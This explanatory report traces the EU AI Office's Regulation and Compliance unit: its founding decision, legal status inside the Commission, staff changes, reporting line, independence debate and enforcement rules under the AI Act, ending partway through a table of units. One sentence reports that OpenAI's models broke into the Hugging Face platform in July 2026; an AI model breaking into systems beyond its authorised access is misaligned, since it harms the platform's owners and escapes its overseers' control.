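# The European AI Office's Regulation and Compliance Unit: how it was founded and where it sits in the Commission

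## What is the AI Office, and how did the Commission set it up?

The Regulation and Compliance unit is part of the European Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI Office), the European Commission's service for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its staff prepare rules and guidance under the Act and contribute to investigations and sanctions. Official charts list the unit as CNECT.A.2, or Unit A2 for short, a code that shows its place in the Commission's structure.

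The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes EU laws, manages the EU budget and in some fields enforces the law against companies directly. Its 27 Commissioners, one from each member state, take formal decisions together as the College of Commissioners. Below them, permanent civil servants work in departments, most of which are directorates-general and roughly resemble national ministries. Each directorate-general is divided into directorates, led by directors, and each directorate is divided into units, led by heads of unit. The AI Office is Directorate A of the digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The Regulation and Compliance unit is the directorate's second unit.

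The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI that companies and public bodies sell or use in the EU. Its subject matter includes bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk AI systems, transparency rules for some other systems, and separate rules for general-purpose AI models, according to Article 1 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and developers build them into many products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises the general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 February 2025 as the date for the bans and 2 August 2026 as the general date. The European Parliament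 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, has since moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. This amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What Parliament proposed

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include an AI Office. National authorities would supervise, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would coordinate them. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted a more centralised system. According to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*, they drafted amendments to replace the Board with an AI Office just short of a full EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *EU Looks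 To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* mentions earlier pushback from conservative members of Parliament and member states against any AI enforcement agency.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments, reproduced in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, would have made the AI Office an independent Union body with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. A management board with one voting member from each national supervisory authority and a non-voting member from the Commission would have run the Office. The board would have appointed an executive director, adopted the budget and decided on the Office's internal structures. The executive director could not have sought or taken instructions from any government or other body, and the Office would have answered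 to Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

Parliament's proposed AI Office would have had more independence than power. It would mostly have issued opinions, coordinated joint investigations by national authorities, mediated disagreements between them, and kept up a regular dialogue with developers of foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models). National authorities would have kept the power to fine companies. Parliament foresaw that this arrangement might prove too weak, and wrote in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) that legislators should then consider an AI agency.

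### Why a Commission department

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. They dropped the independent body but kept its name and the Board it was to replace. *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post that relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, says Parliament's idea was reduced to an office inside the Commission during the negotiations. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the texts from before and after the deal.

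Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, which also relies on Euractiv, describes a draft decision that would place the Office inside the Commission with a separate budget line. In January 2024 it was apparently still undecided whether the Office would have its own political objectives or work as an extension of the unit already responsible for the AI Act.

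The Commission did not explain in its final decision why it preferred a department to an agency. In the recitals, it argued that the EU needed expertise in AI and a structure to oversee the most advanced models, then placed the office within DG CNECT without further argument. In *Recital 148* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the legislators cited the need for central expertise at EU level, which an agency could also have supplied.

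The negotiators' reasons can therefore only be inferred. Political resistance to an agency is one plausible reason. Timing is another, and the documents offer more evidence for it. Parliament's Office would have been created by an article of the AI Act itself, so it could not have existed before the Act did, while a new part of an existing department needed only a Commission decision. A third possible reason is that the Act gave the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so it made sense for the Commission's own staff to do that work.

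### The Decision of 24 January 2024

The Commission adopted its decision about six weeks after the political agreement, and well before the Act became law. Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future 'European Artificial Intelligence Office'* notes that Parliament and the Council were still examining the December deal that day. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May, and it was signed on 13 June.

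The European Commission founded the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which has nine articles and was signed by Thierry Breton, then the Commissioner for the internal market. The AI Act did not yet exist, so the text refers to it throughout as "the forthcoming Regulation". In recital 8, the Commission explained that the Decision had to enter into force before the Act so that preparations could begin as soon as possible. The Decision entered into force on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the Act. The same recital leaves room to revise the Decision once the Act is in place. Legislators have since defined the AI Office in the Act by reference to the Decision of 24 January 2024, and they kept that reference when they amended the Act in 2026.

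Article 1 establishes the Office and makes it part of the administrative structure of DG CNECT. Recital 6 adds that the Office is subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan, so that plan includes the Office's priorities for the year.

The tasks are in Articles 2 and 3. Article 2 gives the Office its main purpose, the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, and four further jobs: to contribute to the EU's international work on AI, to help other policies benefit from the technology, to support the development and use of trustworthy AI, and to monitor AI markets. The Office therefore has a promotional role next to its supervisory one. Article 3 contains fifteen tasks under the Act, which fall into roughly four groups:

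- Supervision of general-purpose models. The Office develops methods and benchmarks for evaluating them, monitors how the rules work, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible infringements, including by collecting complaints.
- Support for the rest of the Act. For prohibited practices and high-risk systems the Office helps national authorities exchange information and work together. It also has to keep enforcement in step with other EU laws that the Commission enforces, such as the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.
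- Preparation of rules. This covers Commission decisions, guidelines, requests for technical standards, codes of practice, and the delegated and implementing acts through which the Commission fills in or adjusts the details of a law.
- Upkeep of the governance system. The Office provides the secretariat of the AI Board, supports the Act's advisory forum and its scientific panel of experts, follows the creation of national authorities, helps with regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems) and writes evaluation reports.

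In the third group, the Office's task is "assisting the Commission" in preparing decisions, guidelines and standardisation requests. In investigations, too, it helps prepare the Commission's decisions. The Office drafts these texts for the Commission to adopt.

Article 5 requires the Office to work with the relevant directorates-general and names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre, as a partner for evaluating and testing general-purpose models. The Office also has to support other departments that want to use AI in their own fields, and to alert them to emerging risks. Under Recital 7, the Office does not affect the functions of other departments or the powers of national authorities, and it should not duplicate the work of EU bodies that already operate under sector-specific laws.

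Article 8 is about money, and there was little new money in it. For its permanent officials the Office had to rely on DG CNECT staff who already worked on the subject or whom the department moved from other tasks. Funds for staff on other types of contract came from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, and operating costs from the part of that programme earmarked for AI. The separate budget line of the reported draft does not appear in the adopted text. More than two years later, in the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to the Act requiring adequate resources for the Office's enforcement work. It names no sum and is subject to the ordinary budget procedure. (How many people the Office has is a question for a later section.)

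In a footnote to recital 7, which makes the Office subject to the Commission's internal processes, the Commission states that it is "not a European Office" within the meaning of the Financial Regulation, the rulebook for the EU budget. A European office in that sense is an administrative structure that the Commission sets up, alone or with other institutions, for cross-cutting tasks. One example is the Publications Office, which publishes the EU's Official Journal. The special budget rules for such offices therefore do not apply to the AI Office, which is administratively an ordinary part of DG CNECT.

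### Legal status under the AI Act

The Act also treats the AI Office as part of the Commission. Article 3(47), in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI systems, general-purpose models and AI governance. "Function" is an odd word for an organisation with a director and staff, since it describes something an institution does. The choice looks deliberate, because the definition adds that references to the AI Office in the Act "shall be construed as references to the Commission".

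Article 64 of the Act, which covers the Office, has applied since 2 August 2025. Its first paragraph, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, requires the Commission to develop EU expertise and capabilities in AI through the AI Office. The second requires member states to facilitate the Office's tasks. If the definition is applied literally, the first paragraph requires the Commission to build expertise through the Commission. This wording is clumsy but harmless, because the name shows which part of the Commission should do the work, while legal responsibility stays with the Commission as a whole.

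The AI Omnibus puts more strain on this arrangement. The new Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to supervise certain AI systems. These are chiefly systems whose provider (the company or body that develops a system and places it on the market) also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, such as AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 75a also gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026.

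The new powers, too, belong to the Commission, because the legislators left Article 3(47) unchanged, though someone who read only those two articles could easily take the Office for a regulator in its own right. Article 75 itself uses both names. It makes the AI Office responsible for certain checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market, then has the Commission entrust those checks to outside bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf.

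The AI Office therefore has no legal personality. It cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name, and it has no powers apart from those of the Commission. If the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model after an investigation by the Office, the fine is a Commission decision, and the provider has to sue the Commission to contest it. The same applies to units within the Office, so Unit A2 "enforces" the AI Act only in the sense that its officials do part of the work behind the Commission's decisions.

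The unit has even less basis in law than the Office does. Neither the Decision of 24 January 2024 nor Articles 3(47) and 64 of the AI Act mention any units. Under Parliament's proposal, a board of national authorities would have decided the Office's internal structure. Instead, the Commission can create, rename or merge units without amending the Decision or the Act. It did not divide the Office into five units until June 2024.

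## How did Unit A2 come about, and to whom does it answer?

Unit A2 is older than the AI Office. Before June 2024, DG CNECT had a Directorate A, for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry, which included a Unit A2, for Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination. The Commission turned the directorate into the AI Office and gave the unit its present name, but the unit kept the code A2 and the same head.

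### The unit that drafted the AI Act proposal

Kilian Gross, a German lawyer, took over the earlier unit on 16 January 2020, according to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*. He had started in the Commission's Legal Service, spent five years in its energy department, and from November 2015 worked in the private office of Commissioner Günther Oettinger.

According to the CV, the unit was responsible for the Commission's White Paper on AI, which built on the work of an expert group and presented options for encouraging the use of AI while dealing with its risks. It came out in February 2020, about a month after Gross arrived, so much of the drafting must have happened before his time. After a public consultation, the unit's draft became the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The unit also updated the Coordinated Plan on AI, which supports the use of AI and tries to align national policies.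 CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, a conference biography, adds that the unit followed the negotiations until the Act was adopted.

The unit that now prepares guidance on the Act is therefore the one that first drafted it. Its officials should know better than most why a given article is worded as it is. This advantage is smaller for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal did not contain the rules on them (law firm CMS, 2024).

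### The reorganisation of June 2024

The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May 2024, with effect from 16 June. Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, notes that this was earlier than expected. Sioli, who moved from director of the old Directorate A to head of the Office, had said that formal approval would take longer. The new structure had five units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

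Kroet calls the Office a restructuring of an existing unit. CMS and Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) write instead that the Commission restructured the whole of Directorate A, an account that fits the official unit codes better. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of a civil society organisation called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compared the old and new structures in *EU AI Office* (2024) and found only a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate.

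That is about right for Unit A2, but the changes around it were larger. The old directorate had also dealt with semiconductors and photonics, which none of the five new units did. The new AI Safety unit (A3) took on a new task, testing general-purpose models. Unit A2's remit seems to have narrowed. Its old name included "policy development and coordination", and "policy coordination" is now part of the name of Unit A4, which oversees the EU's AI strategy. If the names are a fair guide, the reorganisation separated the regulatory and promotional halves of Gross's old unit.

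CAIDP Europe welcomed the timely creation of the Office but regretted "the opacity that has surrounded it". The Commission had founded the Office in January and published its internal structure only 18 days before the change took effect. CAIDP Europe asked for a real consultation on what each unit would do. It also asked about the role of the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers, which is responsible for fundamental rights, and how the Office would coordinate with the bodies that govern the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms). The Commission can rearrange its units by internal decision and had no legal duty to consult anyone, so CAIDP Europe's complaint is about good practice.

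Table.Media described Gross's unit as the most important of the five. Most of the heads of unit were in place from the start, but on 17 June Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed two vacancies, the head of AI Safety and the chief scientific adviser, with news of both expected over the summer. A few days earlier, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) had cited a report by the news site Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, would head AI Safety. He did not get the post, and it stayed vacant for a year and a half.

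### Changes since then

The table below compares the posts at the start with those on 16 November 2025, as listed in the Publications Office of the EU's *Official Directory of the European Union* (2025). It also includes later news.

| Post | June 2024 | 16 November 2025 | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Lucilla Sioli | Lucilla Sioli | Still listed in 2026 |
| A1, Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet | Cécile Huet | |
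| A2, Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross | Kilian Gross | Gross moved to Directorate C |
| A3, AI Safety | Vacant | Lucilla Sioli (acting) | Matthieu Delescluse, December 2025 |
| A4, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska | Małgorzata Nikowska | Still in post in January 2026 |
| A5, AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey | Martin Bailey | |
| A6, AI in Health and Life Sciences | Did not exist | Saila Rinne | |
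| Lead Scientific Adviser | Vacant | Vacant | Alessandro Abate, by August 2026 |
| Adviser for international affairs | No name reported | Juha Heikkilä | |

The most important change for Unit A2 is that Gross has left. Some time after June 2024 he had also become Deputy Director of the AI Office. The CPDP biography gives him both titles, but the official directory lists him only as head of unit, so the deputy role was probably an additional title rather than a separate post. On 26 November 2025 the Commission announced his appointment as director of the enabling and emerging technologies directorate, also in DG CNECT. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reproduces the statement, which gave no start date. He has since taken up the post. Two later biographies, EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross* and AIDAQ's *Kilian Gross*, describe him as director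 there and his time at Unit A2 as over.

It is less clear who replaced him. The November 2025 directory predates his move, and the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*, updated after May 2026, lists the units but not their heads.

Sioli still appears to be in charge. The directory lists her as director in November 2025, and a 2026 listing in Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* has her in the same post. Wikipedia is weaker evidence than an official chart, though its entry for Gross agrees with his own biographies.

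Delescluse's appointment filled the vacancy at AI Safety. Bertuzzi (2025) reported it on 19 December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, and expected further leadership changes because of a recent departure, presumably Gross's. Delescluse had been acting head of the research strategy unit in the same department. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's trouble in filling senior posts to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states.

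The search for a scientific adviser took longer still. On 3 August 2026, the day after the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. The Office therefore had no scientific adviser for its first two years, although the Commission had presented the post as central to the Office's scientific work.

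The sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Sciences, probably dates from 1 July 2025, when DG CNECT carried out a large restructuring. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in June, in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*, that the restructuring was meant to strengthen DG CNECT's work on platforms, AI and cybersecurity. The unit certainly existed by November. According to the European Cancer Organisation's *Saila Rinne*, its staff handle policy and investment for digital health technologies. The new unit did not change Unit A2's place in the hierarchy.

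### The reporting line

The reporting line from the head of Unit A2 to the College of Commissioners runs through four people. The posts of the three senior officials among them are as listed in the November 2025 directory.

- The head of unit organises the drafting of guidelines and legal acts, as well as the unit's part in an investigation, and is responsible for the texts that the unit sends up.
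- Lucilla Sioli, as director, runs the AI Office. She divides the work between the units and settles differences between them, for example if the lawyers in Unit A2 and the technical staff in the AI Safety unit disagree about a model.
- Thomas Skordas, a Deputy Director-General, oversees the AI Office together with the directorates for emerging technologies and future networks.
- Roberto Viola, the Director-General, heads the whole of DG CNECT. He is responsible for its staff, its budget and its annual management plan.
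- Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is the Commissioner in charge. She sets the political direction, takes proposals to the College and answers for the Office in Parliament. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports one such reply, to the Polish member Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models.
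- The College takes the formal decisions.

The roles of the officials in this list follow from how Commission departments generally work. The AI Act gives no powers to a director or a Director-General.

Under Article 101 of the Act, for example, only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials in the AI Office investigate and draft the decision. It then goes up through Sioli, Skordas and Viola, and the Commission's Legal Service and other interested departments comment on it. Virkkunen presents it to the College, which adopts it by a majority of its members if they do not all agree. CMS compares this to the Directorate-General for Competition, where officials also build the case and the Commission imposes the fine.

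Unit A2 also drafts guidelines, which the Commission issues under Article 96. Under its rules of procedure, the College can adopt a text in writing, without discussing it at a meeting, if no Commissioner objects before a deadline. The rules also let it authorise a single Commissioner or a Director-General to take management or administrative measures in its name. Routine steps in an investigation could therefore be approved well below the College, but a first fine against a large AI company would almost certainly go to the College itself.

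The two advisers are outside this chain, and the Commission's chart of the Office shows both in a separate branch from the units. *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the European Commission's announcement of May 2024, said the Office would work "under the guidance of a Lead Scientific Adviser". This guidance concerns the scientific quality of model evaluations, so Abate can tell officials that a test is poorly designed, but he cannot order Unit A2 to rewrite a guideline. Heikkilä is further from the unit, since the directory lists him among the advisers of DG CNECT as a whole and not under Directorate A.

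### The dispute over independence

Most of the people above Unit A2 are also responsible for promoting AI. The European Commission's official page *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* says DG CNECT works to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies and wants Europe to become a leading continent in AI innovation. The two roles already overlap at the level of Sioli, who directs both the units that fund research and encourage companies to use AI and the units that supervise those companies.

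Critics fear that the promotional role will weaken the supervisory one. Parliament's 2023 plan for an independent office expresses this concern most clearly. Tudorache helped to draft that plan but, if Contexte's report was right, was willing to work in the version that the Commission built. CAIDP Europe worries instead that a digital department will neglect fundamental rights unless the justice department has a defined part in the work.

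A more recent dispute concerned industry's access to the top of the unit's chain of command. In 2026 the Commission appointed Siemens chair Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Critics said this gave industry lobbyists influence over policy, weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back parts of the AI Act (Stan, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, 2026). The Commission replied that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027, and that it had set safeguards for the period afterwards (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026).

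Snabe advises Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He has no role in enforcement, so the episode is not evidence of interference with Unit A2. It does show that the Commissioner who would present a fine to the College also takes advice from a senior figure in an industry that the Act regulates.

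The case for an office inside the Commission rests on speed, authority and links to other enforcement. Thierry Breton, the Commissioner who signed the founding Decision, argued that the Office would give the Commission the expertise to lead the implementation of the Act and make Europe a global standard-setter (quoted in Eunews, 2024). Speed is the easiest to document, since the Office existed before the Act did. On authority, CMS stresses the Office's far-reaching powers, which it has because it belongs to an institution that can already fine companies. CMS also expected the Office to work closely with other Commission departments, such as the competition department, to make up for investigative powers it lacked in 2024. But CMS was describing the arrangement more than defending it, and neither CMS nor Breton answered the worry about promotion.

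The links to other digital enforcement have become more useful since August 2026, when the Office began to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms that the Commission already polices under the Digital Services Act. But these links are loose for a single department. In the November 2025 directory, the two platform directorates report to a different Deputy Director-General, Renate Nikolay, so the first superior they share with the AI Office is Viola.

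The defenders' best argument is the comparison with competition enforcement, where the Commission has fined powerful companies for decades without an independent agency. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the competition department does not also have to help the industries it polices grow. The EU treaties forbid Commissioners to take instructions from governments or other outside bodies, but the pressure critics worry about could come from the Commission's own industrial policy. The courts offer only a partial remedy, because a company can challenge a fine it considers too harsh, but it is much harder for anyone to challenge the Commission's failure to open an investigation.

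## What is the unit charged with doing?

No law lists Unit A2's tasks. The closest thing to a mandate is a short paragraph in the Commission's announcement of 29 May 2024. The Commission wrote that the unit "coordinates the regulatory approach to facilitate the uniform application and enforcement" of the AI Act, in close contact with the member states. It added that the unit would contribute to investigations, possible infringement cases and the administration of sanctions.

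These verbs are modest, which suits a law that national authorities mostly apply and under which the unit itself cannot fine anyone. In a recruitment notice of late 2024, the Commission wrote of "coherent" rather than "uniform" application and enforcement. The change is probably accidental, even though "uniform" suggests the same result in every member state and "coherent" might also mean consistency with other EU laws. The Commission had already used both words in the May announcement, "uniform" for the unit and "coherent" for the Office as a whole.

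RegHorizon's biography of Kilian Gross, written while he still led the unit, is more concrete. It says the unit prepares guidance documents, implementing acts and delegated acts, and supports codes of practice, technical standards and international cooperation on AI regulation. It doesn't mention investigations or sanctions, perhaps because the Office could not yet fine anyone when Gross was in charge. A biography on a third party's website is weaker evidence than a Commission notice, but it is the best evidence for what the unit itself produces. The Commission publishes the finished documents in its own name, so the unit's part in any one of them has to be inferred.

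### Guidelines and legal acts

Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, but member states must take them into account when setting penalties. The Commission published an early set, on prohibited practices, in February 2025, the month the first eight bans took effect. They predate the ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes these guidelines as legal explanations with practical examples. It also lists companion guidelines on what counts as an AI system, and credits both sets to the Commission.

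In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required further guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can meet both the Act and EU product laws without duplicating work. They also required guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale. The Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for that monitoring, but the legislators made it voluntary, on the principle that the Commission should adopt binding conditions only where strictly necessary.

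Implementing and delegated acts, by contrast, are binding. The Commission uses an implementing act to settle how a law works in practice, after a committee of member state representatives has given its opinion. It can use a delegated act to supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

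*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, covers evaluations of general-purpose AI models and the proceedings that can lead to a fine. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure it runs on, and this access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

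The draft regulation would have given providers at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, called this disproportionately tight in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), and the adopted version gives them at least 21. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The fining powers had begun eight days earlier.

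Unit A2 probably drafted this regulation, given the biography's list, but it may not draft every implementing act under the AI Act. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the European Commission invited comments until 13 January 2026 on draft rules for sandboxes, and the 2024 announcement assigned support for sandboxes to Unit A4.

### Standards, codes of practice and the AI Board

A standard turns a general legal requirement, such as accuracy, into technical specifications. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations, which write the standard. Once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that it covers.

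In May 2023, the Commission sent its first request for AI standards to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The AI Act was still under negotiation, and Unit A2 still had its old name. The standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. They also want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product law.

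The biography describes the unit only as supporting this process. In the slide presentation *EU policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Gaudillat (2025), the assistant to the Office's director, lists standards among the Commission's priorities, along with the code of practice for general-purpose models and the preparation of guidelines and legal acts, but does not assign any of this work to a particular unit.

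The Office coordinates the drafting of voluntary codes of practice, which companies, researchers and other interested parties help to write. The code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025. A later code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. By mid-August 2026 the Commission had published a first list of more than 180 signatories to that code, including OpenAI, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The biography again describes the unit as supporting this work, while the 2024 announcement gives the coordinating role to the Office as a whole.

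Providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but signing one does not create a presumption of conformity. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission no longer needs an implementing act to approve a code, and publishes its assessment instead. If it finds the labelling code inadequate, it can still impose common rules.

The unit's work with member states is harder to document. Its main forum is presumably the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives. According to a commentator's blog post, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the agenda for the Board's ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation between market surveillance authorities. Brinsa does not mention Unit A2, but the unit's officials have good reason to attend because the Commission has to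 involve the Board when it issues guidelines and take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses a code.

### More work under the same name

The unit's name has not changed since June 2024, but its potential workload has grown considerably. The 2024 description mentions the application and enforcement of the AI Act without specifying which parts, so it would still be accurate if legislators gave the Commission more of the Act to enforce.

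The legislators planned part of this growth from the start. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

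The Commission also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on other companies' models, and whistleblowers. Some politicians want the Office to be even more active. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

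The AI Omnibus went beyond the original plan. The 2024 Act already allowed the Office to supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council made this competence exclusive, extended it to companies within the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group) and added AI on the largest platforms. Under the new Article 75(1), the Office alone supervises:

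- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system
- AI systems that constitute, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act

There are four exceptions for systems based on a provider's own model. National authorities remain responsible for:

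- systems related to products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys or medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2)
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial supervision
- systems for the administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8)

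In the adopted text, these exceptions do not apply to AI on very large platforms and search engines, although CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) presents them as limits on the Office's whole remit.

The Office's competence also depends on a company's role. It covers providers of these systems, but deployers (the organisations that use them) only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. If a company trains a model and builds a chatbot on it, the Office supervises the company. An unrelated employer that uses the chatbot to screen job applicants answers to a national authority. So does a start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model, unless the app becomes part of a very large platform. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's internal privacy regulator, continues to supervise systems used by EU institutions.

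Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the services whose AI features now fall under the Office. For these services, the starting point is the company's existing risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. Officials can use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could hinder joint cases.

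Penalties can also be higher for AI systems than for models. Breaking one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The Office can impose daily penalty payments and recover the full cost of its enforcement work from companies that break the rules. If a national authority makes a reasoned request for action against a system in the Office's remit, the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

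Based on the 2024 description, the legal side of this work would most naturally fall to Unit A2, though the Commission can assign it elsewhere in the Office.

### The draft regulation on proceedings

At first the Commission wanted to settle much of the enforcement procedure for AI systems in an implementing act. A 2025 working paper of the Council of the EU describes this plan and compares the national authorities' supporting role with the one they play in EU competition cases. Parliament and the Council instead wrote the main powers into the Act itself, in Articles 75a to 75d. They left the Commission to specify how limitation periods work and how companies can see the evidence against them.

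The Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026. According to Rijo, it has nine articles and a disclaimer that it contains only the preliminary views of the Commission's services. The draft covers access to the file, the protection of business secrets, and time limits for fines.

Under the draft, companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The July regulation on general-purpose models is an example of how such a system can work. The accused company itself receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Named external lawyers, economists and technical experts can see almost the whole file unredacted, but may not share what they read, even with their client. The company can contest the evidence without learning its competitors' secrets, but it has to trust advisers who cannot tell it everything they know.

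The AI Act gives the Office five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends if it was continuous or repeated. Once the decision is final, the Office has another five years to collect the fine. The draft lists six investigative steps that would each restart the period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. If an infringement ended in March 2027, the Office would normally have until March 2032 to impose a fine. If it took one of the listed steps in March 2030, it would have until March 2035, and further steps could extend the deadline to March 2037 at the latest.

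The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, broadly supports the rules on file access and limitation periods. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), it asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of those involved on time limits. Under the July regulation, anyone who volunteers documents in a case about a model agrees that the Commission may grant access to those documents under the rules on file access, so a small supplier might hesitate to hand over evidence against a large customer.

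The consultation closed on 9 November 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year. The text was still a draft when the institute published its comments on 19 November. A short delay would do little harm, because the five-year periods are already in the Act and a company needs the file only when the Office has a case against it.

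## How is the work divided between the units, and are there enough people to do it?

The AI Office has six units, but the Commission recruits enforcement staff mainly for two of them, Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3). The table gives each unit's published task. The Commission described the tasks of the first five units in its May 2024 announcement. The sixth unit is newer, and its task comes from a biography of its head. The Commission's current web page on the Office names all six units without describing them.

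| Unit | Published task |
|---|---|
| A1, Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development, and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative for generative AI in industry and the public sector |
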